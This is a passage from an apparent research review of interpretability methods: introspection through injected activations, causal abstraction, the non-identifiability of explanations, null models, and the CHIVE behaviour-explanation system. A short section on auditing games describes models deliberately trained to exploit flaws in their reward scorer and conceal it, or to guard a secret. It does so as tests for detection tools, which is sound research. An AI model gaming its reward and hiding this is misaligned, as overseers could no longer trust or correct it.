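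Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA seems too broad, because the digit classifiers show the effect without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public. Nief and colleagues did show that the effect is fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when they removed its usual opening instruction, which begins "You are Qwen". In students trained to prefer cats or eagles, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. The students seem to have learned a response to a familiar opening rather than a lasting preference.

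### Asking a model about its own activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), whose results first appeared in 2025, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can notice a change to their activations. For each of 50 words, such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added one of these directions to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

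A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, it would complete 100 such trials without a false alarm only about one time in twenty.

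A model that writes about dust before reporting the injection could have inferred the injection from its own text, but that can't explain a report that comes first.

Injections might also make models more likely to say "yes" in general. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Alternatively, the model might claim to detect something because this lets it talk about the concept. But when Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%.

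Some other models fail the first of these controls. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the apparent detection was only a general shift towards "yes".

### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest models with public weights. They left incoherent answers out of these rates:

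| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection (best layer) | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept (best layer) | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time. Its wrong answers were unrelated to the right answer, though one would expect them to be related if it had partial access to the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, they name the right concept when the injection itself makes them likely to output the word.

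Their controls were stricter than Lindsey's, and the results were more mixed. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even under one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported its own injections more often than this, so it probably does detect some of them. But the absence of false alarms in trials without an injection does not guarantee that a model's reports are reliable when its activations have been disturbed.

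*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected concepts to two groups of features. "Gate" features normally push the model towards answering "No". "Evidence carrier" features become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress many of the same gates.

Interventions support this account. When the experimenters returned the gate features to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to the values they have during an injection, in trials without one, the model claimed to detect an injection in up to 25% of trials. Returning all the carriers of the most important gate to normal roughly doubled that gate's activity. The evidence about individual carriers is weaker, because there are hundreds of thousands of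 them and no small group makes much difference.

The mechanism seems to come from a late stage of training. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages, began to distinguish trials with injections from those without only after a stage that trained it to favour the better of two answers. Gemma can detect more than its ordinary answers show, since suppressing its tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate for weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

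*Latent Introspection* (2026) never lets the model write while the injection is active, so the model cannot get clues from its own text. It has to rely on activations stored from earlier in the conversation, which makes a simple urge to say the injected word a less likely explanation for detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that in an experiment of this design on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

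### Is "introspection" the right word?

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report about its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and that dependence must not run through the model's written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely turn the state into words. Lindsey admits that the experiments don't directly demonstrate this last condition.

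*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states or only respond to an irregularity and then report it. The gates and carriers fit the second description at least as well as the first. They explain how an unusual activation changes "No" to "Yes", but the experimental results on them can be explained without assuming that the model represents the activation as its own thought.

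Lederman and Mahowald don't think that ignorance of the content rules out introspection. They compare their results with psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection. As they interpret it, people detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking and then invent an account of what it was. If human introspection works like this, a model's failure to identify the content is not a reason to deny that it introspects. This argument depends on that account of human introspection being correct.

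Another of Lindsey's experiments is evidence of a broader ability. Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to answer a question with the irrelevant word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. It normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, it tended to say the word was intentional. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations, and not only the text, to decide whether an answer was its own. Injections affected these answers most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests that "introspection" covers at least two mechanisms.

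"Detection of injected activations" describes what the experiments have established better than "introspection" does. "Introspection" suggests that the model could also report its reasons or goals accurately, which would need separate tests.

### What each explanation borrowed

Wang and colleagues showed that one feature makes GPT-4o misbehave, and they could have shown this without borrowing the idea of a character, or "persona". But that idea gave them a reason to expect the same feature to respond to villains in fiction, and it offers an account of why insecure code and criminal advice go together. Nadaf's comparison of reckless and cautious speakers gives the idea support that doesn't depend on resemblance.

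Cloud and colleagues derived their result from how training changes weights, so they did not need the word "subliminal", a comparison with human perception, or an earlier case in which numbers had transmitted a preference. Their argument is certain under its assumptions, but the language-model experiments fall largely outside them. This weakness is the opposite of the persona account's. The steering-vector account of those experiments is based on interventions in a few small models.

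The concept of "introspection" mainly gave the researchers a question to ask. Psychology didn't predict the gates or the evidence carriers, and the evidence for them would be just as good if the researchers had described the task as fault detection.

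## How many explanations fit the same experiments?

The experiments on injected activations fit both "introspection" and "fault detection", so they can't show which explanation is better. An explanation is non-identifiable when the available evidence can't distinguish it from incompatible explanations. The term comes from statistics. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, and measuring the total more precisely doesn't help.

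*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways that different explanations of a neural network can fit the same evidence. In underspecification, the evidence is too limited to decide between them. For example, a network's answers to clock sums may fit both rotation and ordinary addition. In overdetermination, the network contains several redundant mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, so explanations that name different mechanisms can pass the same tests.

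Researchers can reduce underspecification by considering a narrower range of explanations or by collecting a different kind of evidence, as they did when they looked inside the networks that add. For overdetermination, they need more targeted interventions, such as disabling several components together. They may also not have to reject any of the explanations, because each may be right about part of the network and wrong only when presented as complete.

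### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, A and B, and is true when exactly one of them is on. There are several ways to build it from simpler operations, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the correct output for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. A network that follows the first computes whether both inputs are on, while one that follows the second computes whether only A is on.

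In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute this function. They searched exhaustively for explanations in two ways, which was feasible because the networks were so small.

In the circuit-first search, they tried every circuit. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer to every test input with the rest of the network removed. They then interpreted each neuron in the circuit as a logical operation by choosing a boundary that divided the neuron's activations into "on" and "off". An interpretation was valid if the neuron was on exactly when the operation required it, given the neurons that fed into it. In one network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each.

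The algorithm-first search started from a formula and looked for neurons that might hold its intermediate results. It then used activation patching on those neurons, and the formula passed if the output always changed as it predicted. Two formulas tested on the same network both passed, and there were 159 ways of assigning their intermediate results to neurons.

The two searches therefore produced over 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, but this total is partly the result of a generous count, which treats each interpretation of a circuit as a separate explanation. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network of the same size. One neuron in that circuit has different activations when both inputs are on, when only one is, and when neither is. It computes "not both" or "neither", depending on which activations one counts as "on".

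The 24 interpretations use only six sets of boundaries. The four that share a set give every neuron the same value on every input, and differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, a later neuron receives "not both" and "neither". Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so it makes no difference whether the later neuron computes "or" or copies "not both". A researcher could create the missing combination by setting the two earlier activations by hand, and could probably eliminate many of the interpretations.

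The disagreements about boundaries and circuits are more serious. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one valid assignment of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

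Nobody can search a language model this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have the same problem, but think anyone who believes this has to show why it would disappear. That seems fair, since a larger network contains many more circuits that could pass the tests.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The algorithm-first search is a simple case of causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed causal system implements a simpler one. Consider a network that sees two pairs of shapes and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results. The network implements this algorithm if there is a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm.

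Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the algorithm, changing the first pair's result changes the answer to "no". To make the same change in the network, researchers run it on shapes whose first pair doesn't match, then copy the part of the activations that the map assigns to the first pair's result into the original run. The network should now answer "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

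Networks usually spread information over many neurons, so the map first converts the activations into new numbers. For example, it might replace two activations, 3 and 1, with their sum, 4, and their difference, 2. Suppose the sum represents the variable and was 10 in the other run. The researcher changes the sum to 10, keeps the difference at 2 and converts back, which gives activations of 6 and 4. This map is linear because it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds.

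A common method called distributed alignment search adjusts the map through training until the swaps give the answers that the algorithm predicts, so the predictions help create the map that researchers use to test them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that several maps may succeed for the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions is not enough to establish where the network represents each variable.

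### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs in order, as one could with texts, even if the list never ended.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the network loses no information about its input.
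- At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these are reasonable, though they accept that the assumptions about activations can fail in some networks.

Roughly, the theorem holds because activations that identify the input contain everything needed to calculate the algorithm's variables. A swap usually creates a combination of values that no single input produces. The map can convert this combination into any activations, including some that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. It can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, like a lookup table, while the network only turns the result into an output.

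The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues looked for both linear and non-linear maps in a network trained on the two-pairs task, using small neural networks as the non-linear maps. Accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs was nearly perfect at every layer with non-linear maps, but fell substantially at the third layer with linear ones. Their most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy in an untrained network with random weights.

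They also studied language models on sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to Mary. The algorithm they tested records whether the giver's name came first or second in the pair, then picks the other name. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Models with random weights don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

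But not every algorithm fitted in practice. On the two-pairs task, one algorithm began by copying the first shape, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the match.

### What supports the restriction?

Philosophers had discussed a similar problem decades earlier. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if we can freely match physical states to program states, almost any object runs almost any program. Searle said that the wall behind him would then be running a word processor. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, an object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this requirement is still not enough for neural networks if researchers can define the parts however they like.

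In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They describe a simple circuit for the two-pairs task. One component checks whether the first pair matches, and another calculates the final answer directly from all four shapes. No component stores whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out by comparing the outputs of the two components. Under one map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. However, changing the result for the second pair means rewiring the circuit, because no component stores that result. Whether rewiring it counts as intervening on the same mechanism is partly a choice.

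Interventions can therefore favour one algorithm over another only if researchers first restrict how the network may encode information. Most allow only linear encodings, and Geiger and colleagues give several reasons for doing so. In the 1980s, Paul Smolensky argued that networks represent concepts as linear structures, and researchers have since found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and board games. In a network trained on the two-pairs task, no group of individual neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal the variables. Linearly encoded information is also easy for later parts of a network to read.

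Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation played the role of a causal variable. But small recurrent networks that repeat sequences use clearly non-linear encodings, and Sutter and colleagues cite other studies as strong evidence that some concepts are also encoded non-linearly. Searching only for linear encodings cannot show that no others exist.

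The case for linear encodings thus rests largely on what researchers have found in other networks and tasks, so experiments that seemed to need very little precedent still rely on it. The precedent concerns the format in which networks store information, and a new mechanism can use a familiar format. But researchers cannot assume that it does. If a search for linear encodings fails, the mechanism may be absent or may use a different encoding.

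The problem arises when researchers say that an activation holds a particular variable in an algorithm. Simpler causal claims, such as that the activation helps to produce the unexplained digits, avoid the problem because they don't depend on how the model encodes information.

### Are linear maps restrictive enough?

Even linear maps can give false results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the absurd rule that a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule. Suppose one direction in a model's activations records the subject's gender but has no effect on verbs, while another determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

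Let gender be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let number be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear map can replace these two values with gender and the difference, number minus gender. For "The man next to the counter", gender is −1 and the difference is −1 − (−1) = 0. A researcher replaces this gender value with 1, copied from a sentence about a woman, and keeps the difference at 0. Converting back gives a number of 0 + 1 = 1, which is plural, so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The verb changed because the map made number depend on gender, although the experiment seems to show that gender controls the verb.

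Sutter and colleagues found maps like this in a real language model. They also studied two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where one plausible algorithm records whether to carry a one. Rotations, a restricted kind of linear map, had failed to find the carry variable, but slightly more flexible linear maps succeeded. Yet when the researchers ablated the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but more likely the model hardly used those dimensions for addition.

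They also varied the activations along both dimensions and recorded the model's answers. The direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the answers. For the genuine rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two directions could line up. These checks suggest that restricting the map only partly solves the problem, and that researchers also need to check whether the model normally uses what they find with the map.

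### New inputs and different purposes

Another reply is to require that the match hold for new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. This is evidence that the maps had learned facts about particular names, not a general method. Geiger and colleagues likewise recommend judging claims about algorithms by how well they generalise and predict.

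How much testing on new inputs helps depends on how different those inputs are. The maps for random networks worked on new sentences with familiar names, and the false connection between gender and verbs held in sentences kept out of training. With an unprecedented behaviour, researchers may not know which differences between inputs matter, so they could easily test the wrong ones.

Perhaps researchers don't need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics appear to describe different underlying things but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen range of questions. Someone who only wants to stop a model from printing digits might use any explanation that identifies an effective intervention.

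However, the two formulations of mechanics make the same predictions for every possible experiment, whereas explanations of a network may do so only for the experiments already tried. Two interpretations of the exclusive-or circuit make the same predictions until a researcher forces an unusual combination of activations. People often want to explain an unprecedented behaviour so that they can predict what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions, which is where the explanations are most likely to disagree.

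### Do explanatory virtues track the truth?

If two explanations make the evidence equally probable, any preference between them must be based on something other than that evidence. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing by explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. By this definition, calling simplicity a virtue implies that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and that claim needs its own evidence.

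Méloux and colleagues discuss three measures of an explanation's simplicity: how many things it mentions, how long it takes to state, and how short a computer program could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. An explanation with one very complicated part is simpler than one with two simple parts on the first measure, but may be more complex on the others. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it involves one more neuron. They found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

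Preferring the simplest explanation would have been misleading for Nanda's network, because ordinary addition is much simpler to describe than the rotations round five circles that the network uses. Weight decay gives some causal reason to expect networks to learn mechanisms with small weights, but such a mechanism may take many words to describe.

Unification has better support, because part of it is ordinary evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation connects the observed results, which they call co-explanation, by

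log [P(all the results | explanation) / product of P(each result | explanation)].

Suppose two explanations each give each of two results a probability of 1/2. Under the first, the results occur together or not at all, so the probability of both is 1/2. Under the second, they are independent, so it is 1/4. If both occur, Bayes' theorem doubles the odds in favour of the explanation that connects them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve "unification" for this advantage averaged over possible results, which one can calculate before seeing any. A high value shows that the explanation would connect the results if it were true, but not that it is true. For example, Le Verrier's proposed planet Vulcan would have connected Mercury's orbit with the rest of Newtonian astronomy, but it didn't exist.

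David Deutsch proposes another virtue, being hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily adjust the explanation to fit contrary evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal version scores an explanation by the log-probability it gives the data minus its complexity, and requires every small change to lower the score. This seems too weak. Asaph Hall's adjusted law of gravity would probably have passed, because small changes to his exponent would have worsened the fit to Mercury's orbit, although he could easily have chosen another exponent if the orbit had been different. Hall's law did fail another test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend, fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody used to construct the explanation.

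Fruitfulness and co-explanation seem to indicate truth because they depend on how well an explanation fits the evidence. Simplicity can at most make an explanation more probable before the evidence comes in. How much more probable it should make it depends on how often simple explanations of networks have turned out to be right. Researchers can learn this only from networks whose mechanisms they have already identified by other means, and an unfamiliar mechanism may not resemble those mechanisms.

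## Which tests can an explanation fail when no known mechanism is available for comparison?

Even when an explanation fits data that nobody used to construct it, the fit is hardly evidence for the explanation if a false one would have fitted just as easily. The philosopher Deborah Mayo therefore asks how severe a test was. A test is severe if the explanation would probably have failed it had the explanation been false, so passing a severe test is good evidence for the explanation.

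Suppose a researcher claims that a feature represents note-taking, and finds it active in fifty answers that contain the unexplained digits. A feature that responds to any digits would also have been active in all fifty, so the claim could have passed this test even if it were false. A stricter test would use phone numbers and notes written in words, because a digit feature would respond only to the phone numbers and a note-taking feature only to the notes.

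Mayo's standard doesn't require an explanation to resemble anything familiar, so it suits unprecedented behaviour. But the researcher has to know how a false explanation would have done on the same test, which is difficult when the true one may be something nobody has thought of. One way to find out is to run the same analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism.

### Dead fish and random networks

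In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains, the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, a thousand comparisons will produce about fifty false positives.

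The paper repeats the exercise with a version of BERT that has random weights and so has learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations for each sentence. Some patterns in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. A probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it hadn't trained on with some success.

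Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this artefact. Results that are much better than chance but no better than those from a random network are harder to deal with. A network with random weights may still preserve information about which words a sentence contains, so a probe may learn to detect words like "awful" even though the network does not judge sentiment in any meaningful sense.

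The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- *Estimation error:* the result depends on the sample, the settings or luck, including the luck of making many comparisons.
- *Misspecification:* even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability:* incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch:* the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by showing that an observer can decode a property and concluding that the network computes it.

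The BERT example combines estimation error with mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch. Null models help less with non-identifiability, because two rival explanations may both fit the trained network and fail on the random one.

Researchers can choose null models to answer more specific questions. They can randomise one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a copy of the model from earlier in training. For the unexplained digits, a copy from just before they first appeared would be especially useful, since it resembles the final model in most other ways. If the supposed note-taking feature works identically in that copy, it can't be the whole explanation.

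The comparison needs few null models. Suppose the real network gives a stronger result than each of 20 random networks. If the real network were no different from the random ones, each of the 21 would be equally likely to give the strongest result, so the chance that the real network would do so is 1/21, or just under 5%.

### Features that look meaningful

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each word in the ordinary models' input with fresh random numbers every time it occurred.

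A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, after reading texts that activated each one. It used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, where random versions scored relatively low. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a feature in a large model reflects anything the model learned.

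Descriptions of features in random networks can be true. If a feature responds only to the word "river", a description that mentions rivers is correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already consists of many things that each occur rarely, and that random networks preserve or even amplify this structure. Spread measures abstractness only indirectly, but it is a more severe test of whether a feature reflects learning, because random networks tend to fail it.

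A random network is a weak comparison for an explanation of how a model performs a task, because the random network can't do the task at all. Wu and colleagues' test of the coset account was stricter because they used trained networks that can't work by cosets. For an unfamiliar mechanism, the most informative null model is probably another network that performs the task without it. But researchers can build one only if they know enough about the proposed mechanism to exclude it.

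### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation can also fail by predicting the wrong behaviour on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its example is an imagined translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and more examples of the same kind can't show which, but a sentence about a male teacher could. The model is biased if it chooses the masculine form just because someone is a doctor.

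They also cite a real case in which researchers used chat-formatted data to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. The explanation would have looked sound if tested only on more chats.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in this sort of prediction. Entrants receive a language model, an olympiad problem it has solved, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict from the model's internals whether it will fail on most of the changed versions. In one geometry problem, for instance, the organisers can vary the sides of a triangle and calculate each new answer with a short program. They plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 for testing, with at least eight models, which would give roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

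The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, on a task where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the activations at the end of the problem was right in 58% of cases (± 7.5 points). A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right in 69% (± 10 points). The organisers conclude that the internals contain useful information. That seems likely, although the probe's 8-point advantage over guessing is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

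The more successful prediction method doesn't describe how the model solves a problem. A model may be less confident when its approach is fragile, so low confidence can predict failure without explaining it. Predictive success therefore supports a mechanistic explanation only if the explanation led to the prediction. The account of the Pizza networks met this condition because it implied that they would do poorly on numbers at opposite sides of a circle.

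Štefánik and colleagues connect their competition with work from 2025 in which Huang and colleagues looked for signs of generalisation in a model's circuits, and Li and colleagues looked for them in attention patterns. Such signs could be part of the cause of generalisation, or they could merely accompany it. Predicting new behaviour can't settle which is true unless the two possibilities lead to different predictions.

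### Behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers can check an explanation most directly when they already know the answer. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden peculiarity, such as a secret objective, and ask a person or an AI agent to discover it. To evaluate an interpretability tool, they compare how well these investigators do with and without it.

One such model exploits flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and conceals this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI investigators a tool that describes activations in English. These investigators found the root cause of this behaviour more effectively than those with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data that had produced it, which investigators in earlier work had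 needed.

Planting the behaviour makes this a severe test of the tool, because the researchers would have recognised a wrong answer. Success is much weaker evidence that the tool would explain a behaviour nobody had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, point out that training a model to have one narrow peculiarity often leaves conspicuous traces. In a game where the model guards a secret word, a successful strategy is to see which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. That strategy is useless if something in the conversation causes the behaviour. They also note that results can vary considerably with the training method.

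In auditing games, researchers also know what they trained the model to do but usually not which internal parts do it, so they can't mark an answer about those parts right or wrong. Other tests plant the mechanism itself. InterpBench, for example, checks whether methods can recover known circuits from specially prepared transformers. Štefánik and colleagues object that such controlled settings reveal little about the most advanced models. Somebody also has to think of a mechanism before planting it, so these tests can't include the kinds of mechanism that would surprise everyone.

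### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

Karvonen and colleagues developed a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and explain behaviour that nobody planted. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The system gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behaviour.
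3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt in various ways, usually 10 to 15 for the evaluation data. After each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs, always using the same question.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. The evaluation uses only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that included a function that multiplies its first input by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses.

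The programmer had named the inputs "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. CHIVE therefore concluded that names suggesting a range were responsible.

This was a severe test of whether the names mattered. If they had made no difference, a fall from 26 mistakes to 1 would have been extremely unlikely. The additional pairs of names also count against the narrower explanation that only the words "max" and "min" cause the mistakes.

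In a less technical case, one of the two models in these examples, Gemma or Qwen, turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy. The experiment could have shown that the phrase was not responsible, even though a reader might have guessed that it was.

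### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to evaluate interpretability tools. For each selected edit, they made a claim that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

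A language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes descriptions of activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* lists the most active features, each with a short description.

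The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a true claim above a false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

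No tool improved any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, and allowing more calls or improving the instructions made no difference.

The tools did influence the predictors. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

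The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other. A language-model judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma chose the streaming channel "xqc" because it was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus inferred that Gemma was thinking of a celebrity, and wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter.

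In another case, the activation descriptions helped. Gemma explained a fragment of code incorrectly, and Opus first attributed this to the surrounding code. The descriptions contained the wrong explanation but didn't mention the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then put the probability that Gemma would repeat the mistake when shown only the fragment at 72%, up from 25%, and Gemma did repeat it. Such successes were too rare, or too often offset by failures, to raise the overall score.

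### What CHIVE leaves out

CHIVE tests behavioural explanations, which are claims about what in a prompt affects the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues state that they don't mean explanations of the model's internal computation. Gemma may never have worked out the correct range, or it may have worked it out before the names overrode it. Renaming the inputs would help in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish these two mechanisms.

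The comparison also excludes tools that intervene on the model, such as steering and activation patching. This is reasonable for a prediction task, because a predictor that could change the model would nearly be running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The lack of improvement is evidence against three ways of reading activations, possibly only in their current form. Activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or they may contain information that better tools could find. The result isn't evidence against mechanistic explanations, because most of the support for those comes from interventions.

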